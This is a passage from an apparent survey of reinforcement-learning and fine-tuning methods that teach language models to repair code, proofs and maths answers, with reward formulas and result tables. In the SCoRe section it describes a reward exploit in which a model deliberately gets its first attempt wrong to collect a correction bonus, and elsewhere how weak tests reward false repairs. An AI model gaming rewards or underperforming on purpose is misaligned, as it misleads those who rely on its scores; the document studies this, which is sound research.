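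The bugs were new, but the model had trained on correct versions of the functions containing them, so it could have memorized some answers. For the smallest model, 18 of the 58.6 points came from reproducing a program in the bank. But what it learned also generalized to 69 functions absent from its training, where it repaired 42.3% of the bugs, compared with 9.3% after GRPO and 5.1% before training.

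The bank can consist entirely of the model's own successful programs, but then a function the model has never solved has no target. On a harder set of problems, the smallest model began with correct programs for only 39 of 103 functions. After training, it repaired 52.1% of the new bugs in those 39 functions and 22.6% of the bugs overall.

None of these models received error messages or test results as input. Tests were used only to select which programs could be targets, so the method trained models to repair code but not to use feedback.

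*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) did include error messages in training, with discouraging results. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and also fine-tuned it to correct its own failing programs, given those messages. Over six rounds, the model's success rate on training problems rose from 59% to 70%. On HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, its success rate fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%, and the share of failing programs it could repair fell from 11.8% to 8.3%.

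The target was any correct program from the same batch, or the dataset's own solution, so it may have had little in common with the failing program. The same small set of added weights also had to learn to write, compare and repair programs. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the problem, but it shows that training on a model's own errors is not enough by itself.

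### Rewarding the lines that matter

A bug fix in a large project may change many lines, but the tests produce a single result for all of them. If the fix succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an unnecessary edit as much as the one that solved the problem. In *BOOSTAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to direct the reward toward the edits that matter.

They trained two reward models on the results of running proposed fixes. The first gives the whole fix a score R. The second gives each block of edited lines a score sⱼ, which determines the block's share of the reward:

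wⱼ = exp(sⱼ / 0.5) / Σ exp(sᵢ / 0.5)

Suppose a fix has two edits, with scores of 1 and 0. Their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so if R is 0.8, the first edit receives about 0.70 and the second about 0.10. The total reward stays the same.

The second reward model learned from crash reports. When a fix failed a test, the report listed the chain of function calls that led to the failure, and edits on that chain received a negative label. This method directly labeled 62% of the labeled edits in failed fixes. The others received cruder labels, based on the edited function or spread evenly over the fix. In successful fixes, every edit counted as good, including unnecessary ones.

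The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion parameters, on Python projects. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, and on Defects4J, a set of 835 Java bugs:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Supervised training on fixes that passed their tests | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with GRPO | 36.1% | 16.4% |
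| The same, then PPO with one score for the whole fix | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| The same, then PPO with credit for each edit | 40.7% | 24.8% |

Line-level credit added 2.4 points on the Python bugs, a small part of the total gain, and 5.6 on the Java bugs. It helped more on bugs with direct evidence from a crash report (3.6 points) than on the others (1.1 points), which suggests that better labels would increase the benefit.

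In February 2026, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good benchmark. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Comparisons between versions of the same model are still useful, but absolute scores are poor evidence of how well a model would repair unfamiliar code.

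### Better first attempts or better repairs?

Training on repair tasks can improve a model's first attempts more than its repairs. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*. They turned compiler errors and failed tests into C++ exercises for GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model. One exercise was to repair a program that accepted invalid phone numbers, and another was to repair one that would not compile because a variable and a function had the same name.

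They trained the model with GRPO and gave partial credit for the phone-number tasks. With bₖ equal to 1 if a program passes check k and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (1/12) · Σ (2bₖ − 1)

A program that passes ten of the twelve checks scores 2/3 and one that passes none scores −1, so the model can usually learn from differences in score even when every attempt in a group fails.

The researchers tested several versions of the model on 26 C++ tasks, with four trials of each. After a failed first round, the model saw the test results and had one more round:

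| Model | Solved in the first round | Solved within two rounds | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, untrained | 1.9% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| Supervised training, 1,117 examples | 23.1% | 39.4% | 21.2% |
| Supervised training, 260 examples | 36.5% | 46.2% | 15.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on phone-number tasks | 43.3% | 58.7% | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on several C++ tasks | 45.2% | 61.5% | 29.8% |
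| Luna, a separately hosted model for comparison | 24.0% | 64.4% | 53.2% |

From the first row to the fifth, first-round success rose by 43 points, while the recovery rate rose by only 14 points. Luna solved fewer tasks on its first attempt than the best trained version but repaired a much larger share of its failures. One possible reason is distribution shift, since the exercises contained prepared mistakes, while in the test the model had to repair its own.

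This was a development project, not a controlled experiment. The prompts changed between versions, the fifth row uses four trials selected for their good results, and six of its 26 tasks also appeared in training. Recovery rates are also hard to compare because a model that solves the easy tasks immediately has only the difficult ones left to repair.

### Repairing proofs

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The checker reports where a proof fails, as a compiler does for code, and often what remains to be proved. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to use these messages to correct proofs.

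The models were first fine-tuned on complete proofs and on corrections of failed ones. In the reinforcement learning stage, half of the inputs were requests for a new proof and half were requests for a correction. This stage used a modified version of GRPO and skipped problems that the model always failed or solved more than 75% of the time. Reinforcement learning improved corrections more than first drafts, probably because the earlier stages had included few good examples of correction.

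On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model proved 88.1% of the theorems when it had 32 tries at each. Allowing two corrections per try raised this to 90.4%. Without corrections, it needed about 128 tries per theorem to do as well. On PutnamBench, which has 644 harder university-level problems, corrections raised the number it solved with 32 tries at each from 43 to 57.

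When the researchers removed the error messages but still let the model revise, performance fell substantially. This suggests that the model used the messages, though they tested this only on MiniF2F. With more room for text and up to five corrections, the model reached 92.7%, slightly above the 92.2% it achieved with 8,192 tries and no corrections.

*Gödel's Poetry* (2025) builds on this system. It uses the trained models to try to prove a theorem directly, and if that fails, it breaks the theorem into smaller parts.

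### Why program output is easier to learn from than prose

A written critique may be wrong, as some of the feedback in *Self-Refine* was, but a test report records what the program actually output. The expected output in the report can be wrong, but developers can often check it against a known solution.

Test results can also determine the reward directly. If a test fails because the answer should be 8, a revision that returns 8 passes that test. If a critique instead asks for a clearer argument, a person or another model has to judge the revision. Tests can score each new attempt, which makes it practical to train on the model's current mistakes. They also usually give the same result each time, so the rewards vary less than a judge model's scores.

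None of these experiments directly compares training on program output with training on equally informative prose, so this explanation is partly an inference. Prose can also be more useful than program output for a single repair. For example, "You forgot the stretch before the first lamp" gives the cause of the error, which the test result does not.

### How incomplete tests teach false repairs

Tests check only the cases that someone thought to include. With lamps at 2, 6 and 9 on a street of length 10, the faulty program returns the correct answer, 2, because half the gap between the first two lamps happens to equal the distance from the start of the street to the first lamp. If all the tests are like this one, the program passes, and training on those tests reinforces the mistake.

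The median CodeContests problem has just one public test. *RLEF* uses private tests to avoid rewarding wrong programs that pass the public tests, but passing the public tests ends the conversation, so the model cannot repair those programs. When Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models feedback from up to 20 tests, the larger model's score rose from 38.0% to 41.2%, but the smaller model's fell from 16.0% to 14.4%.

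Tang and colleagues trained one model both to repair programs and to write tests that expose remaining errors. The model reads the current program before writing a test, so it can target that program's mistakes. For example, in a problem about street lamps, if the program never checks the distance from the start of the street to the first lamp, the model can write a test that places all the lamps far from the start. The model earns a reward for a test only if the expected output matches a reference solution's and the test exposes a mistake in the current program or in other attempted repairs.

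For repairs, the reward in the first round is 1 if the repaired program passes the test it had failed and every test it had passed before, and 0 otherwise. This discourages repairs that fix one case by breaking another. In the second round, the corrector receives a test from the test writer, and the test's expected output may be wrong. The reward therefore depends only on hidden tests. Following a mistaken test does not increase the reward, which encourages the corrector to check the feedback against the problem. The finished 7-billion-parameter system solved 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with about 25% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training.

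A model that writes its own tests may make the same mistake in the test and the repair. In an example from *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a bug occurs only when a list is empty. A model that overlooks that case may repair the program for other lists and then test only those. Tao, Peng and colleagues therefore used two separately trained copies of Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a test writer and a corrector. The test writer doesn't see the repair, and the corrector can't change the test.

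A test receives zero reward unless it fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. Tests that meet this requirement receive a reward between 0.2 and 1, depending on how well they separate correct fixes from incorrect ones. Supervised training raised the share of tests that met the requirement from 22.2% to 39.6%, and GRPO raised it to 62.2%.

The corrector trained with one reliable test per problem and earned these rewards:

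| Result of the final repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 0 |
| Fails the chosen test | 0.1 |
| Passes the chosen test but not the full set | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes everything on the first attempt | 1.5 |

The large difference between 0.2 and 1.0 discourages repairs that satisfy only the visible test. The bonus for a correct first attempt discourages the model from waiting for feedback before solving the problem properly. On SWE-bench Verified, the results depended heavily on who wrote the tests:

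| Source of tests | Untrained corrector | Trained corrector |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test writer | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test writer | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Benchmark's own tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

With poor tests, both correctors scored lower than their first attempts would have. The trained corrector lost 3.7 points, almost as many as the untrained one. With the trained test writer, the full system scored 11.4 points higher than the original first attempts, but 7.1 of those points came from better first attempts.

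Training with feedback seemed to improve revision itself. When given the trained test writer's tests, a corrector trained with feedback rose 4.3 points, from 68.3% to 72.6%, while one trained without it rose only 1.6 points from 68.7%. When Tao and colleagues replaced the reliable training tests with model-written ones, the final score fell from 72.6% to 70.9%. Under their reward rule, a correct repair that fails a mistaken test earns only 0.1, so training on bad tests can lead the corrector to abandon correct repairs as well as accept wrong ones.

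## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to correct itself?

In the previous section, the corrector usually had an error message or a failed test to work from. In self-correction, the model has only the task, its own draft and a request to look again. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two of Google's Gemini models to do this with a method called SCoRe. After every first attempt, right or wrong, they sent the model the same message, telling it that there might be an error and asking for a corrected solution.

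In one example, a number n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model had to find the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192, but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its own remainder, 1, before multiplying. This gave 24, which leaves the correct remainder, 3.

The model received no new information about the problem between the two attempts. It may have learned from training to notice mistakes, or it may have just benefited from working out the answer again. Training can also improve the first attempt, as it did in several earlier experiments.

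### Two ways that supervised training fails

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at problems from MATH, then built two kinds of training data from the results. One followed an earlier method, STaR, and kept only the conversations in which a wrong answer became right. The other, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. Pair-SFT resembles self-corrective learning, except that one model both writes the first answer and corrects it. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right.

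These are the results on 500 test problems, with SCoRe included for comparison. The last two columns follow from the published figures.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
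| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

One cause of the poor results was distribution shift. The training data contained the original model's mistakes, but training also changes the model's first drafts, so the new model makes different mistakes. To test this, Kumar and colleagues had the Pair-SFT model correct two sets of drafts during training. It got better at correcting a fixed set from the original model, including drafts for problems outside its training data, but worse at correcting its own.

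The programming results show the same pattern. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3% and almost matching SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the Pair-SFT model revised its own programs, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

The other cause was behavior collapse, in which the model learns to make little or no change on its second attempt. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unchanged. When trained with right-to-right examples, the Pair-SFT model did not fix or spoil any of the 500 answers.

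Reinforcement learning addresses distribution shift by training the model on mistakes it is making now, which avoids the problem that Wu and colleagues found with inserted errors. However, it does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved together, the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

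On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by learning to repair its first attempt or by learning to solve the problem immediately and repeat the answer. The reward therefore doesn't favor learning to repair, even though only that strategy helps when the first attempt at a new problem is wrong.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. Let y be the first attempt, y′ the second, and R equal 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first stage maximizes

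E[R(y′)] − β · KL(first attempt)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The weight β was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. Because the penalty discourages the model from improving its first attempt, the main way left to earn more reward is to make a better second attempt. (A much weaker penalty applies to both attempts throughout training.)

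The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

- reward for the first attempt: R(y)
- reward for the second attempt: R(y′) + α · [R(y′) − R(y)]

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. To see the effect, suppose the model tries one problem four times, with a different outcome each time, and the update compares each second attempt's reward with the average of the other three. The difference is the advantage:

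| Outcome | First reward | Bonus | Second reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Harmful flip | 1 | −10 | −10 | −0.67 | −14 |
| Recovery | 0 | +10 | 11 | 0.67 | 14 |
| Stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

In this example, the bonus makes the update about 20 times stronger when the second attempt changes the outcome and has no effect when it doesn't. The model still gets a reward for repeating a right answer, but a much larger one for correcting a wrong answer.

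The bonus applies only to the second attempt. If the first attempt also received credit for it, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 points in total and two right answers only 2, so the model could score higher by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing this kind of exploit while developing a method that also rewards corrections.

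Removing SCoRe's first stage reduced the improvement between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus reduced it to 2.6. Two points on this test is ten problems, so these comparisons are weak evidence about how much each part contributes.

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the two stages to GRPO to train a model to write programs that redraw charts, although this model could see the chart its first program produced. They got the best results when they scored only the final attempt.

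### How much SCoRe improved mathematics and code

The paper reports a 15.6-point gain in self-correction on MATH. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points from one attempt to the next before training, but rose by 4.4 points after it. Of the gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The model mainly learned which answers to leave alone, though unlike the collapsed models it still corrected some wrong ones.

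SCoRe improved repairs more on HumanEval's Python problems. One task was to count the even and odd digits of a number. The model's first program failed on the minus sign of a negative number, and its second program removed the sign before counting.

| Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
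| SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

Here the first attempt got slightly worse, so all of the improvement in the final score came from revision. The model had trained on a different set of programming problems, so what it learned carried over to new tasks of the same kind.

Kumar and colleagues described the gain on MATH as the first significantly positive one for self-correction without outside feedback, but Stav and colleagues have since found gains in newer models with prompting alone. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision. When they let it continue for ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then leveled off.

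### Rewarding better answers or better verdicts

SCoRe never asks the model to say whether its first attempt was right. Two related methods handle this decision differently.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, introduced RISE, which came shortly before SCoRe. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each one becomes a training example with a better answer as the target. The target comes from a stronger model or from the best of 16 new samples by the model itself. RISE then uses supervised fine-tuning with a weight on each target:

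weight = exp(R/τ)

Qu and colleagues weighted right answers exp(1/τ) times as much as wrong ones, where τ controls the size of the difference. They also subtracted the average reward for each problem, since otherwise easy problems would dominate training. They repeated the process with new attempts from the improved model, which reduces distribution shift.

RISE does not train the model to judge answers. In the paper's example, the retry message says that the last answer was wrong, whether or not it was. This could lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the system takes a majority vote over all the attempts. The vote can still select the right answer if the model gives it often enough.

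*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly trains a model to judge its own solutions. The model writes a solution, checks it and gives a verdict. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and tries again if not. Training begins with a few thousand supervised examples. These contain the model's own wrong solutions, each followed by a verification that rejects it, and end with a correct solution. The loss covers the verifications and the final solution but, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, not the wrong solutions.

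The next stage is reinforcement learning, which has two versions. In the outcome version, the whole response gets a reward of 1 if its last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the process version, each solution and each verdict gets its own reward, 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 1 to the remainder problem, rejects that answer, then correctly answers 3 and accepts it. The process version gives −1 for the first solution and 1 for each of the other three steps. If the model had accepted its first answer, both the answer and the verdict would have received −1.

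| Method | What earns a reward | Training for verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Both answers, and progress between them | None |
| RISE | Each improved answer, through its weight | None |
| S²R, outcome version | The last answer | Supervised examples |
| S²R, process version | Every answer and verdict | Supervised examples and a separate reward |

Ma and colleagues tested both versions on the same 500 MATH problems:

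| Model | Untrained | After supervised start | Outcome version | Process version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 81.6% | 84.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2-Instruct, 7 billion | 51.2% | 61.2% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct, 8 billion | 48.0% | 49.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |

In S²R, a separate reward for verdicts made them more accurate but did not consistently improve final accuracy. Xi and colleagues' critic did benefit from a reward for judgment, possibly because the two systems use verdicts differently. In S²R, a verdict directly determines whether the model stops. If the model accepts a wrong answer, that answer becomes final and the response earns −1 even in the outcome version.

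Most of the 30-point jump for Qwen2.5-Math did not require S²R's particular format. Training on the same number of long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that checks and corrects its work as it goes, raised accuracy to 80.2%, while training on the dataset's original solutions raised it only to 58.0%. Learning to check and retry may therefore account for much of the jump, but the long solutions also differ from the original ones in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much.

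### Is the second attempt worth the computation?

A second attempt uses more computation, so the fairest comparison is with a system that writes the same number of independent answers.

Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when the model wrote 32 independent solutions and the majority answer was chosen, and by 10.5 points when it wrote 16 independent solutions and revised each one once. Revising 16 solutions therefore raised accuracy by about three points more than writing another 16 from scratch.

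Another model was trained with reinforcement learning to get the first answer right, but not to revise it. Its first attempts were 61.8% correct, compared with 60.0% for SCoRe's first attempts and 64.4% for SCoRe's second attempts. Training for revision therefore raised final accuracy by 2.6 points, but the system had to write two answers. When the model trained for one attempt tried to revise its answers, its accuracy fell to 59.4%.

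RISE gives a less favorable result when the model has no outside teacher. Qu and colleagues compared five successive attempts with five independent ones on GSM8K, with a majority vote in both cases:

| Source of better answers in training | Model | One attempt | Five independent | Five successive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Stronger model | Mistral, 7 billion | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
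| The model itself | Mistral, 7 billion | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| The model itself | Llama 3, 8 billion | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

Revising earlier answers beat starting over each time only when the training targets came from a stronger model. Qu and colleagues suggest that the self-taught versions needed more than the single round of training they received. An increase over several attempts is not enough to establish self-correction, since the self-taught Llama 3 gained more than eight points by revising but would have gained 15 by starting over.

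Qu and colleagues argue that successive attempts can reach answers that independent ones can't, because earlier attempts give the model more text to work from when an answer is too hard to produce in one step. They found that the version with a stronger teacher solved some problems that a much larger number of independent first attempts had not. They don't expect this to help when the model lacks a fact, and they think training it to revise might then only encourage it to invent answers.

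### Can a model learn to notice its own mistakes?

A solution can contain evidence of its own error. In one problem, a custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each, and the model must calculate what percentage of the working day is spent cleaning. A small model calculated 250% and identified this as impossible, but repeated the same calculation without finding the cause. After training in self-correction, the model again calculated 250% and at first wrongly attributed the error to the multiplication by 100. It then identified the actual mistake, which was counting one day instead of five, and corrected the answer to 50%.

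The example from *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) shows that noticing a mistake and repairing it are separate abilities. Some errors, like the one in the remainder problem, are hard to notice. The wrong answer of 1 was as plausible as the right answer, so the model could find the error only by checking the arithmetic.

Ma and colleagues compared two ways for a model to check its own answers. When Qwen2.5-Math solved the problem again and compared the answers, it accepted 91% of its right first answers but rejected only 57% of its wrong ones. When it examined the answer without solving the problem again, it accepted 83% of the right answers and rejected 68% of the wrong ones. They chose the second method for training, despite its lower overall accuracy, because it made the model less likely to accept whatever it had written. Reinforcement learning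 then made the model's judgments of its answers more accurate, raised the recovery rate and lowered the harm rate.

A model that detects more of its errors does not necessarily solve more problems. In the step-level study's comparison using Llama-3.1, a model trained with S²R flagged 54.6% of incorrect steps, while one trained with the study's own method flagged 33.2%. Yet the second model solved more MATH problems, 51.0% against 48.7%. The study treats S²R as a supervised baseline, so its S²R model may not have gone through the reinforcement learning stage.

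### How the recipe has held up

The step-level study also separates better reasoning from better correction. Its method uses preference training instead of SCoRe's reinforcement learning on new attempts, and it has two stages:

1. Given a correct partial solution, the model learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one.
2. Given a partial solution that ends in a wrong step, it learns to prefer a phrase such as "Wait a second" followed by the corrected step, over continuing from the mistake.

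The second stage used 8,416 fixed examples. Averaged over seven models, both stages together raised accuracy by 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on GSM8K. The first stage alone, which contains no corrections, raised it by 0.90 and 0.31, so learning to correct steps added only 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. The second stage also depended on the first. Without the first stage, one version of Qwen2 scored 53.1% on MATH, slightly below the 53.9% it scored before any training.

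Three of the more recent models improved less than average. The researchers suggest that these models already corrected themselves often, so there was less to teach them. This is plausible, but the supporting figures are hard to interpret because the study defines its self-correction rate as the accuracy of corrected solutions, then discusses it as how often models correct themselves.

Abbasloo and Cheng tested SCoRe more directly by retraining it as a baseline on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with the same two stages and the same bonus. Across nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single answer did worse than SCoRe for Qwen (54.1%) but better for Gemma (37.0%).

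They then tested whether the models had learned when to change an answer. Each model answered 327 questions and read opposing arguments from 17 challengers, including itself, before giving its final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B before and after SCoRe:

| First answer | Challenger's answer | Share of cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 39.9% → 40.4% | 53.3% → 49.1% |
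| Wrong | Right | 16.4% → 14.6% | 84.1% → 86.1% |
| Right | Right | 28.3% → 30.4% | 98.7% → 99.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15.4% → 14.5% | 3.5% → 3.2% |

If π is the share of cases in a row and r is how often the final answer is right there, overall accuracy is Σ πr. Its change splits exactly into two parts:

change = Σ Δπ · r(before) + Σ π(after) · Δr

The first part measures the benefit of starting in easier situations, which are easier mostly because the first answer is better. The second measures whether the model makes better decisions in the same situation. For Qwen, SCoRe gained 0.85 points from the first part and lost 1.29 from the second. For Gemma, it gained 1.80 points from the first part and 0.17 from the second, though the second gain was too small to distinguish from zero. In this test, SCoRe improved the models' first answers but not their judgment about when to change them.

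Rewarding the model for judging its own answer did not solve this either. Abbasloo and Cheng trained another version to judge its answer before committing to it. The second part of its change was −1.03 points for Qwen and −0.44 for Gemma.

This does not refute the original findings. SCoRe trains a model to recheck its answer after a neutral message, while in the new test the model must respond to an argument that may be wrong. The retraining was also short, at 250 steps for Qwen and 100 for Gemma, compared with 3,000 in the original mathematics experiment. Still, a general ability to recognize errors should have helped the models judge those arguments. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave the models identical first answers and arguments before and after SCoRe training, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.4 points.

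### Revising within a single answer

Reasoning models make it harder to tell a first attempt from a revision. Ma and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as checking and correcting itself while it reasons. By the time such a model gives its first answer, it may already have rejected several others. A test that compares only the first and second answers counts those corrections as part of a better first attempt.

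Developers can train a model to revise its work within a single response by rewarding only the final answer. The outcome version of S²R does this. It treats all the solutions and verdicts as one response, so if the model finds a mistake and goes on to reach the correct answer, training makes the whole sequence more likely. Kumar and colleagues saw that the model trained with SCoRe also occasionally corrected itself in the middle of an attempt, before it was asked to revise.

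## Can outside feedback be turned into a skill that no longer needs it?

Users usually want a good answer on the first try and have no critic at hand. Several methods therefore use critiques only during training.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give an example. The task is to find the shortest path from the start (S) to the goal (G) through open cells (dots), avoiding walls (W):

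```
S...W.
..W..W
..W...
.G..W.
W....W
```

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered that no path existed. A much larger model pointed out in a critique that it could step right and then down. Llama then gave a correct path: right, down, down, down.

The model did better on this puzzle while the critique was in its prompt. It wrote the revision y′ from p(y′ | x, y, f). Training can then raise p(y′ | x), the probability of giving the same answer without the draft or critique. The imitation learning method of Scheurer and colleagues did this with human comments. Most newer methods keep collecting new answers and critiques as the model changes.

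Rewards alone may not fix such a mistake. With ordinary GRPO, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid, presumably because that answer is sometimes right and the model's attempts to find a path usually failed.

### Training on the revision or on the critique

Song and colleagues call their setting reinforcement learning from text feedback. The model answers, a critic comments, the model revises, and a program or judge scores both answers. They propose two additions to the usual rewards.

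Self Distillation makes good revisions more likely as first answers. It minimizes

−mean of [A · log p(y′ | x)], with A = R(y′) − average R(y)

where R is the reward and the average covers the first answers to the same problem. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and every revision is right. If A compared the revisions with one another, as GRPO does, it would be zero. Compared with the first answers, each revision gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

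In theory, the update should also multiply each term by p(y′ | x) / p(y′ | x, y, f), because the model had seen its first answer y and the feedback f when it wrote the revision y′. On one set of competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio averaged 142 for a complete answer, which is far too extreme to use. Song and colleagues dropped the ratio. This biases the update, but training was more stable and the results were better.

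Feedback Modeling trains the model to predict the critique, by minimizing −log p(f | x, y), rather than to write a better answer directly. The model can learn from this even when every attempt fails, because each critique describes a particular mistake. The paper's mathematical analysis supports this explanation, but only for a simplified model early in training.

The table shows the accuracy of first answers, without critiques. Stories received a score from 1 to 10.

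| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Self Distillation | Feedback Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (distance to the nearest zero) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
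| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both methods beat one-attempt GRPO in every comparison, but by only two to eight points on MATH500. The gains on puzzles were much larger, perhaps because the same program generated the training and test puzzles. Except on Binary Matrix, simply rewarding two attempts improved first answers little more than rewarding one did.

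The critic had 235 billion parameters, and its critiques sometimes contained the solution, as when it listed every cell on the path for the grid above. Some of the gain may therefore be ordinary distillation from a stronger model, and the researchers did not train on that model's own solutions for comparison. But Self Distillation did worse when they replaced the critic's explanations with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the explanations did matter.

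### Other ways to learn from a critique

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds revisions to the group of answers that GRPO compares. Each problem's group contains seven first answers and one revision, which the update treats as if the model had seen only the problem when writing it. In the revision's part of the objective, p/(p + γ) replaces each token's probability p. This function rises fastest when p is small, so the model learns more from correct steps it would rarely have written without help.

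GPT-4o wrote the critiques. These are average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, again without critiques:

| Training | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Best version of GRPO without critiques | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique gives only a verdict | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique gives a verdict and the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
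| Critique explains the errors step by step | 47.1% | 68.3% |

A bare verdict produced a little over 40% of the gain from full critiques. Explanations had a much larger effect on problems that a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5 had failed four times in a row. The model corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers after a step-by-step critique and 2.1% after a verdict. GPT-4o produced usable critiques for only 60% of these answers, and the 36.5% covers only those. Counting the rest as failures lowers the figure to about 22%.

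Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, use supervised training instead. A teacher model criticizes a draft and writes a corrected answer ŷ, and the student minimizes

−log p(ŷ | x, y, f)

This is the standard loss for a corrector, but the researchers then test the student as a generator, with only the problem in its prompt. They expect it to have learned to avoid its old errors.

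Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 46.9% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 43.7% after training on the teacher's answers alone (ordinary distillation) and 41.3% before training. Much of the advantage over ordinary distillation comes from one test, AMC23, where its ten-point lead amounts to four questions out of 40.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the critiques. It used the same drafts and target answers throughout and changed only the critique:

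| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the draft's own error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Comes from an unrelated problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Is always the same generic text | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

The content of the critiques affected the student even though it received none during the test. But on MATH-500, by far the largest of the three tests, relevant critiques led to a score only 1.5 points higher than generic text did.

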